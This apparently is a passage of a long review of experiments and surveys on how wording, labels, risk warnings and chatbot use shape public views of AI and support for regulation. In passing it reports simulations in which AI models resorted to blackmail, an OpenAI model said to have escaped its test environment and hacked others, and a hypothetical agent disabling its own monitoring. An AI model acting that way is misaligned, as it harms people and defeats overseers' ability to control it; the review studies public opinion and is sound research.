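Another 97 of the 815 participants read three articles about the dangers of AI. One was an overview of catastrophic risks. Another was a newspaper report about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google and warned about the technology. The third described simulations by Anthropic in which AI models, including its own Claude, resorted to blackmail.

These readers became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (a factor of 37). Since a single reading session could change opinions, the questions were not too crude to detect a change, and the participants were not too set in their views. The simplest explanation for why human-like wording did not change opinions is therefore that it has little immediate effect.

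The researchers compared these readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive. But the questions changed between the two surveys, which makes that comparison less reliable. All the groups started with an average of about 3.2. After the reading, the people who had seen warnings averaged 3.07, while the other four groups averaged between 2.44 and 2.88. The warnings therefore probably left people more worried about loss of control than neutral articles would have.

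The subject of the neutral articles seems to have mattered too. People who read about language models were about 0.4 points more worried about losing control than people who read about recommendation systems, a far bigger gap than the wording produced. Both versions of one language model article described how little researchers understand these systems.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, before and after the reading. Those who read the warnings used more human-like language afterwards. The paper calls the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, below the researchers' own threshold for moderate evidence.

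Most participants were under 40, and three quarters used AI at least occasionally, so many had already formed a view. A phrase such as "the model thinks" may have little effect on someone who has read it hundreds of times. Hou and colleagues also point out that a tiny effect could add up over years of reading, which a session of about forty minutes can't show. They didn't ask participants about support for regulation.

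### Human-like descriptions and trust

An earlier experiment on trust had a similar result. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short advertisements for eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps. Participants compared the products in a pair, one described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. About 640 of the 954 participants chose which product they would trust more for their own use, making nearly 5,000 choices in total. They picked the product with the human-like description 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce.

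The exceptions were personal assistants and recommendation systems, which people chose about 56 per cent of the time when the description was human-like. The preference for human-like personal assistants appeared in both halves of the study, although the second half used a different type of human-like language. This may be because people expect an assistant to resemble a person. For drones, participants preferred the plain description in the first half but not in the second.

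Participants' comments suggest that they thought more about what a product did than about how the advertisement described it. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." Others distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. The forced choice is a weakness of the method, because it shows which product people trust more but not whether they trust either.

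### "AI", "algorithm" and "computer program"

Labels made more of a difference in Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In the first of two experiments, 397 people, mostly British, each rated one of ten terms without any explanation of what the system was. In the second, each of 622 people read about a workplace decision. Either a system assigned an employee to check a machine part, or it judged an employee's performance from recordings of phone calls. The description of the system was the same apart from its name. Six of the terms appeared in both experiments:

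| Label | Human-like (1–5) | Controllable (1–5) | Trust to assign work (1–7) | Trust to judge performance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 3.52 | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.69 | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.64 | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 3.91 | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.93 | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.43 | 4.60 | 3.67 |

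People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than any other term, but its score was still below the midpoint, so on average they disagreed that it has a mind, intentions or feelings. They also rated it as harder to control than a computer program or a robot. The result for robots is more surprising, because someone thinking of the Terminator would presumably find a robot at least as hard to control. Perhaps people thought of factory robots, or were reassured that a robot is an object they could unplug.

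The ten terms did not include "assistant". The closest was "decision support system", which scored 2.33 for human-likeness and 3.37 for controllability, both about the same as "artificial intelligence". So a name that suggests help didn't make a system seem more controllable. But few people knew the term, so this is weak evidence about a word as familiar as "assistant".

The job affected people's trust more than the label did. People trusted an "artificial intelligence" about 2.5 points more to assign maintenance work than to judge an employee, while the largest gap between labels for the same job was 1.2 points. People also didn't prefer the same label for every job. They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than any other label to judge performance, but less than any other to assign work. In the first experiment, the label did not clearly affect whether people thought a system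 could beat a human at any of 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

Langer and colleagues suggest that labels mattered here because participants knew almost nothing else about the system. They expect the effect to shrink when people learn how a system works or how accurate it is. This would explain why Hou and colleagues, who gave people several pages of facts and wrote about AI in both versions, found so little effect. It would also explain why the name "killer robots" hardly changed opinions of autonomous weapons, since respondents already knew the subject was a weapon. A label may therefore matter more in a headline than in a long article. These experiments also took place before ChatGPT, when "artificial intelligence" was a vaguer idea to most people than it is now.

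### Telling people what they are about to use

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) described a chatbot to participants, who then used it to plan a holiday. A customer-support worker typed the chatbot's answers without knowing how the researchers had described it. Some participants read that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", both of which suggest competence. Others read that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager".

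People expected chatbots described as competent to be easier to use, but after the conversation they gave higher ratings to those described as incompetent. Willingness to keep using the service averaged 4.25 on a five-point scale after a low-competence description and 3.42 after a high-competence one. The kinds of words people used in the conversations did not clearly differ. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people judge a system against their expectations, so they would be impressed by a toddler who could book a flight but disappointed by a professional who didn't know a hotel's luggage policy.

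By contrast, people who expected a warm chatbot talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it afterwards, however competent they expected it to be.

In a separate study, 80 people read the same four descriptions without using the chatbot, and their preferences were the reverse. Their willingness to try the service averaged 2.95 for the competent-sounding descriptions and 1.50 for the others. A company that calls its product a professional assistant may therefore attract more users but also disappoint more of them.

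The groups were small, with about 28 people for each description in the main experiment and 20 in the others. The human operators performed well, so low expectations were easy to exceed. A chatbot that often failed might have confirmed people's low expectations of a "toddler".

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives. They asked 310 people to talk for about half an hour with an AI companion for mental health. One group read that the AI cared about their well-being, another that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

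As MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports, 88 per cent of the people who had read that the AI was caring believed it, and 79 per cent of the third group believed that it was neutral. Only 44 per cent of those who had read that it was manipulative believed it. People in the "caring" group also rated its mental health advice more highly. People were thus less likely to accept that the AI was manipulative than that it was caring, at least when its replies were polite.

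### Why expectations may matter more in use

The conversations in this experiment grew more positive or more negative over time, depending on what users believed about the AI. People who thought it cared about them wrote more warmly, and the language model replied more warmly, which gave them further reason to think it cared. Suspicious users wrote more negatively and got more negative answers. Scientific American reported that this loop didn't occur with ELIZA, whose fixed rules adapt much less to a user's tone. Reading a newspaper article can't start such a loop, because the text stays the same whatever the reader believes.

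Using a system also lets people compare it with its description, as the holiday planners did. Khadpe and colleagues provide the best evidence that use can change a description's effect, because they tested the same metaphors on users and non-users and found opposite effects.

These experiments differ from the one by Hou and colleagues in what participants were told, as well as in whether they used an AI. "This AI will try to deceive you" is a factual claim about a particular product, while "the model thinks" is a turn of phrase. Hou and colleagues found that claims about danger affected people although phrasing did not, and their participants used no AI during the study. The content of a description may therefore explain much of what looks like an effect of use. To separate the two, researchers could give everyone the same claim about a chatbot's motives and let only half of them talk to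 it.

### The comparison that the assistant argument needs

None of these experiments tested whether calling the same system a "tool", an "assistant", a "companion" or an "agent" changes how dangerous people think it is or which rules they want for it. Hou and colleagues write that few controlled experiments have measured how language affects people's views of AI. Trust and willingness to use a product are poor substitutes for views on danger and regulation, because someone can happily use a chatbot and still want the government to test it.

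The closest evidence on "tool" and "agent" comes from Hou and colleagues, who found that describing AI as something people use, rather than something that acts, barely changed worry about losing control. This is some evidence against the idea that calling AI a tool makes people less worried. It is less informative about "assistant", which suggests a role that is both human and subordinate. Sounding human might make a system seem more capable of acting alone, while sounding subordinate might make it seem safer, and these effects could cancel out in a survey.

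A direct test would also have to distinguish whether a label misleads people or informs them. A product that a company calls an agent can usually do more without asking, so it is reasonable to expect more risk from it. Researchers could show every participant a label but tell only half of them exactly what the system can do, for example that it reads email and makes purchases. If "assistant" lowered concern only among people who saw the label alone, the remedy would be to tell people what the product does. If it also lowered concern among those who knew what the system could do, critics would have a much stronger case against the word itself.

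## Experiments with risk messages and support for regulation

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, explicit warnings changed people's opinions but human-like wording did not. Other researchers have tested warnings on much larger groups. A warning could change how dangerous people think AI is, whether they want companies to develop it, or which rules they support, and these don't always change together.

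### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, for example through biased decisions and false information. Experts raised this distraction hypothesis in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, and in 2023 *Nature* published an editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to that editorial.

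Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its present harms. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ more in content than in style.

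Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. In June, they rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This held even among people who had just read about extinction.

Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, whereas the American voters whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed thought existential risks would be much more damaging. The wording of the question may explain the difference, since someone can call both mass unemployment and human extinction highly "significant".

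The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. A dash means that there is no result for that month.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

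Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, about three would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, three results in the table remained statistically significant: both increases in the first row and the February increase in the second. The headlines therefore made existential harm seem more plausible, and in one experiment they did the same for present harm.

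Only the 0.42-point drop in May supports the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = .051), and the June experiment did not reproduce it. Based on the June statistics, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered this rating by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. However, half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

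The experiments are good evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't make individuals less concerned about present harms, at least right after reading them. People don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used when announcing it. Yudkowsky had similarly objected to comparisons with films.

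### The attention of governments and funders

Institutions could get distracted even if individuals don't. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that spends more on one problem has less for others. Freire and colleagues point out that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

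Swoboda and colleagues examine one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, attracts investment and so draws attention away from present harms. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. They accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract governments. But proponents of the argument would still have to show that talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

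Events after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 give a rough test. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Web searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose.

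The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms. None of these measures shows what would have happened without the warnings, because ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI.

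*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at web searches over a longer period. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite several famous warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Talk of extinction can hardly have crowded out other searches if so few people looked it up, although search data don't show what officials discuss in meetings.

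### From worry to support for regulation

In an experiment from May 2024, researchers asked participants directly about regulation. Hou and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason for including warnings in their own study. About 3,000 American adults read a definition of AI. Some then read an invented news article of roughly 400 words about its benefits, and others read one about its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, for instance, the benefits article described personalised teaching, and the risk article described the possibility that students would no longer learn to write. The risk article also mentioned errors, surveillance and harm by unfeeling robots.

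On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points. It lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. It also led to 0.31 points more agreement that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI. The benefits article raised expectations by 0.40 points and support for development by 0.24, but it had no clear effect on support for regulation.

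The experiment has two weaknesses. The published text gives the same figures for support for development as for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair of figures may be a copying mistake. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't do this in the control group, which had no article to read, so control participants may have been slightly less careful on average.

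Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental impact with 2,142 Americans. One text described how AI can save energy, mainly in buildings. The other described AI's own electricity use and emissions. Whether the message was attributed to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

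The negative text lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points, from an average of about 42 in the control group. That increase is significant in a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction (p = .027), but would narrowly miss significance in the more common two-sided test. The positive text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points. The paper's summary reports this drop as a finding, although it could easily be due to chance (p = .069, also one-sided).

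The changes that the two negative messages caused are easier to compare as percentages of the length of each scale:

| Outcome | Article on AI's risks | Text on AI's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI has good effects | −13% | −15% |
| Support for developing AI | −11% | – |
| Support for regulation | +3.5% | +2.7% |

Both messages changed beliefs roughly four or five times as much as they changed support for regulation, as one would expect if effects shrink at each step from a portrayal to a policy preference. The article also changed support for development much more than support for regulation, so researchers who ask only whether people support AI can't assume they know what rules people want.

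A message may have more effect on support for a policy that closely matches it. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. Support rose by 15 points after the positive text, which was largely about saving energy in buildings. Similarly, a warning that an AI agent might disable its own monitoring could raise support for a rule about monitoring more than support for "regulation" in general, but these experiments didn't test this.

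Neither experiment clearly shows that good news about AI makes people want fewer rules. This is only weak evidence against the fear that positive portrayals of AI make the public complacent, because the positive texts were short and the estimates are imprecise. People also wanted rules without any mention of conscious machines, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

### Emails to state legislators

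Legislators are harder to study than the public because few of them answer surveys. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment from late 2021 that used emails instead. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed the offices of about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. They then recorded who clicked on a link, registered or attended.

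Some offices received an email with a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others received neutral information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasised either ethical problems or economic and international competition.

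*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that engagement was 34 per cent higher with a story than in the control group, and 28 per cent higher with expert information. These increases are relative, so if 30 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, about 40 would have responded to a story and 38 to expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expertise, and the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones.

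Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more. So did states that had not yet passed laws on AI, which means an email can win some attention for AI where legislators are new to the subject. The experiment measured whether legislators clicked on a link, but not whether they changed their minds or would vote for a bill. The stories came from real events, so the results don't show how legislators would react to a comparison with Skynet.

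### Experts and a lecture audience

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to comparing a dramatic warning with a plain one. It surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, mostly academics. Each read one of four texts: AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the safety problem, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

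No text changed opinions significantly, although they shifted slightly towards concern. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but it didn't persuade them clearly more than the others did. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the texts.

Field also found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, which suggests that experts too are divided between seeing future AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. Those who expected a tool without its own goals also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want more attention to catastrophic risks.

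Experts in the tool cluster knew less about safety research. Of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 41 per cent thought they could always turn an AI off, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it well. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism, and that cartoonish versions of the risk, such as the Terminator, may contribute. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety, so their worry could explain their familiarity with the research.

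Longer exposure may have more effect on people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed the argument for another 35 minutes with Kestin, who raised objections. Audience questions followed.

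Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The event had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The audience was also unusual in that its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts fits Field's results, and suggests that small effects on experts don't rule out larger effects on the public.

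### Science-fiction warnings and plain ones

Campaigners have tested many messages about AI to find which ones make people want to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times.

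Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly AI could improve and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. Films help people picture a takeover, but may also make the danger seem as unreal as a superhero villain. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

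A ranking shows which message people prefer, but not whether any message changed their views. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade people, as the headlines about existential risk did when Hoes and Gilardi tested them. A vivid message about a familiar subject can rank low. One of the least popular messages, about mental health, began "AI was a good therapist" and then described a user who no longer knew what was real.

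Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the themes. In focus groups in July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The account that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally turned to possible catastrophes. The recommendation is consistent with the American ranking, but focus groups without a comparison group can't show that the order matters.

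The FrameWorks Institute goes further in avoiding science fiction. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes its research, which involved 8,255 Americans in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments between December 2022 and August 2024. The resulting guide, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises campaigners to define AI as "a computer process designed to identify patterns in large amounts of data" and to use those patterns to make predictions or support decisions. It says this definition counters myths about consciousness and autonomy, and it advises against saying that AI "thinks" or "decides".

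That definition suits the systems that score job applicants or advise the police, but it fits the agents of 2026 less well. Telling people that AI autonomy and consciousness are both myths could leave them unprepared for an agent that works around a restriction.

A proper comparison would give people the same facts about the same AI danger, once as a science-fiction story and once in plain language, and then ask about specific rules. None of the studies above did this. Experiments on other subjects have mixed results:

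- *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about their own lives as if a distant risk had come true. Compared with reading a plain description, this made the risk feel closer by almost 0.4 standard deviations. It raised support for policies on satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations and on science funding by only 0.16.
- *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared letters from an imagined person in the future with a factual report on climate change, in an experiment with 1,654 parents. The letters did no better at raising support for climate policies or willingness to donate, even when they were personalised.

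Stories may help more when people have few opinions about a subject. Most parents have heard a great deal about climate change, while hardly anyone has thought about satellite security. If stories do work this way, a vivid one might have influenced views of AI more in 2020 than it would now. The tasks also differed, since writing about one's own life takes more involvement than reading a letter.

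### How long the effects last

The experiments with headlines, articles and expert texts measured opinions soon after people read the material, and the Harvard survey measured them soon after the lecture. These studies can't show whether the effects lasted until the next day, let alone until an election. If the 0.21-point increase in support for regulation halved every week, for example, only about 0.01 points would remain after a month.

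People may also support a rule without caring much about it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025, people in five countries ranked AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. They argue that campaigns about jobs and children could make AI a higher priority and lead to independent audits and safety tests, which might also reduce catastrophic risks. But they acknowledge that such campaigns could end with age limits for chatbots, or prompt the industry to dismiss the subject as a moral panic.

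Opposing messages can cancel much of a warning's effect. When Bingaman and colleagues gave people both the social progress and the Pandora's box texts, support for AI was near the middle. At Harvard, the audience's estimates of risk rose even though they heard objections. However, most of the arguments came from one side, and the audience had chosen to attend.

Support for regulation itself seems to withstand objections fairly well. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. It presented most policies with the strongest objection to each, and voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its choice of objections may have affected the answers. The poll also measured opinions people already held, which may be more stable than opinions they had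 just formed while reading an article.

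## What using assistants does to people's views

Some people talk to an AI assistant every day, and they may spend far more time doing that than reading warnings about AI. Years of harmless help could make AI seem safer. Long conversations could also make it seem more like a person, because an assistant replies politely, remembers earlier remarks and calls itself "I". A user could form both impressions or neither.

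### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the unreleased chatbot LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language, announced in June 2022 that it was sentient. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness persuaded him. *Personality testing of large language models* adds that he compared its grasp of feelings such as worry to a human child's. Google and most scientists rejected the claim, and the company suspended and later dismissed him.

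In the transcript Lemoine published, he tells LaMDA about *Short Circuit*, a 1986 film in which a robot has to convince people that he is a person, and asks whether LaMDA needs help doing the same. LaMDA's training text presumably contained many such stories, so it could have played the part of a sentient machine without feeling anything.

*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2024) treats Lemoine's claim as one example of a wider habit, among scholars and journalists, of describing language models in human terms. But Lemoine got the idea from talking to the system, not from a careless article, and he knew far more about such systems than most users do. Technical knowledge does seem to make some people more sceptical. The philosopher David Chalmers told MIT Technology Review (*Minds of machines*, 2023) that if he had encountered LaMDA or ChatGPT in the 1990s, when nobody could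 have explained how they worked, he would have considered them quite likely to be conscious, but that he thought it unlikely when they actually arrived.

### ChatGPT users and consciousness

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, who study the mind at the University of Waterloo and University College London, surveyed 300 Americans in July 2023 and published the results in 2024. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. The researchers had expected the reverse because, as Colombatto told McKenzie (2024) in *Tool or conscious entity?*, "if you use it frequently, you kind of see it as a tool".

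Respondents rated ChatGPT from 1 (clearly no conscious experience) to 100 (clearly conscious). Sixty-seven per cent chose a number above 1, which Live Science reported under the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The headline overstates the result, because a person who answers 5 probably means "almost certainly not" but still counts towards the 67 per cent. The average rating was about 26. A Polish survey of 1,736 people, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, counted answers the same way and got 74 per cent. When pollsters ask directly whether sentient AI already exists, about one American in six says yes.

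The link with use looked different a year later. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, questioned 410 Americans in July and August 2024. This time they asked separately about three kinds of AI: digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "social AI" such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for company. Respondents reported their use on an eight-step scale from never to more than once a day. They also answered quiz questions and could change their answers after seeing advice that they believed came from ChatGPT. The table shows how much each further step of use added, with the other two kinds of use held constant:

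| Kind of AI used | Consciousness attributed to ChatGPT (1–100) | Share of conflicting advice accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Social AI | +4.5 | −2.3 |
| Digital assistants | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Chatbots | +0.3 | +0.7 |

Neither figure for chatbots differs clearly from zero, but the figures for social AI are much larger. On this estimate, someone who used a companion app several times a day would rate ChatGPT about 32 points higher for consciousness than someone who had never tried one. People who often used Siri or Alexa took more advice but did not rate ChatGPT as more conscious. Using AI as an assistant therefore seems to go with relying on it, while using it as a companion seems to go with believing it has a mind.

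The 2023 link might have come partly from people who used companion apps as well as ChatGPT, though nobody has tested this. There could also still be a modest link with chatbot use, since the margin of error extends to 1.6 points per step. The average rating fell from about 26 to 22 between the two surveys, but Colombatto and colleagues attribute this to differences between the samples and doubt that growing use caused it.

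### More use, as much worry

Pew's surveys of American adults suggest that using an assistant does not strongly reassure people, because concern about AI barely changed as assistants spread. The share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in mid-2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025. The share who were mainly concerned about AI was 52 per cent in 2023, 50 per cent in mid-2025 and 52 per cent again by June 2026.

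These totals could still hide a fair amount of reassurance. Suppose that trying ChatGPT makes a person 15 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned. Use grew by 16 points, so national concern would fall by:

0.16 × 15 = 2.4 percentage points

A drop that small is hard to distinguish from sampling error, and a few months of bad news could cancel it. The surveys rule out a very large calming effect but not a moderate one.

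Comparing users with non-users addresses the question more directly. The American data that Bullock and colleagues analysed are of limited use for this comparison, because their measure of exposure combined using AI with reading about it, and the two may shift views in different directions.

A German survey separates the perception of risk from the wish for rules. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend on which others and estimates how one answer changes the probability of the rest. The best predictor of whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity was whether they expected it to make everyday life easier. The model gives these probabilities:

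| AI will make everyday life easier | Sees AI as an opportunity | Sees AI as a risk | Strongly fears AI will become uncontrollable | Thinks the planned EU rules are not strict enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 15% | 66% | 64% | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 27% | 49% | 43% | 33% |
| Somewhat agree | 51% | 26% | 23% | 27% |
| Strongly agree | 68% | 15% | 23% | 26% |

(The rest saw AI as both a risk and an opportunity.)

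Expected usefulness accounted for 49.6 per cent of the variation in whether people saw a risk or an opportunity, but 0.0 per cent in whether they wanted legal requirements for AI. About 90 per cent wanted them, so there was little variation to explain. The model's figures imply that support is close to 90 per cent in both the top and bottom rows of the table.

However, people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to think the planned EU rules were too weak. A survey that asked only whether there should be rules would miss this. An assistant that makes life easier might leave people's support for regulation intact but make them want less strict rules.

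The survey measured people's interest in AI and how useful they expected it to be, but not whether they had used it. Someone can expect AI to be useful without having tried it, or try it without expecting it to be useful. The researchers also decided in advance which groups of answers could influence which, so the directions of the network's arrows partly reflect their assumptions. Someone may refuse to believe that AI will make life easier because they fear it.

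### Companions

A companion app is on call like an assistant, but it presents itself as somebody, like a sentient machine in fiction. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Eighty-two per cent had used AI to look things up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion.

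Few young people seem enthralled by their AI companions. In most countries, they were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it high, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. Around 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers note that lonely people may turn to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share from an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

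Much of this companionship comes from ordinary assistants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults before an experiment. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8 per cent of all respondents did so every week. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product made for companionship.

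People who start using an assistant for tasks can gradually come to use it for company. *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* (Wise, 2025) describes a marketing professional in Ohio who was working full time while looking after her mother and two children. She tried ChatGPT because she wanted a digital personal assistant. She noticed that it answered kindly when she wrote kindly, and a bond developed from there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also saw warmth between user and AI reinforce itself in their experiment.

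People can bond with an AI without believing it is sentient, just as they grow attached to cars and to characters in novels. But how an AI is presented can affect that belief. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), people who watched a short video presenting language models as companions credited the models with more mental capacities than people whose video presented them as tools or machines. The viewers had not chosen a companion, so the kind of person who seeks one out can't explain this result, as it might explain the link with companion apps.

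### What happens when researchers assign the use

Enthusiasts use AI more than sceptics do, so if users are less worried about AI, or readier to see a mind in it, they may have held those views before they started using it. Colombatto told McKenzie that her survey could not show whether use changes attitudes or attitudes lead to use. The cleanest way to find out is to assign people at random to use a chatbot or not.

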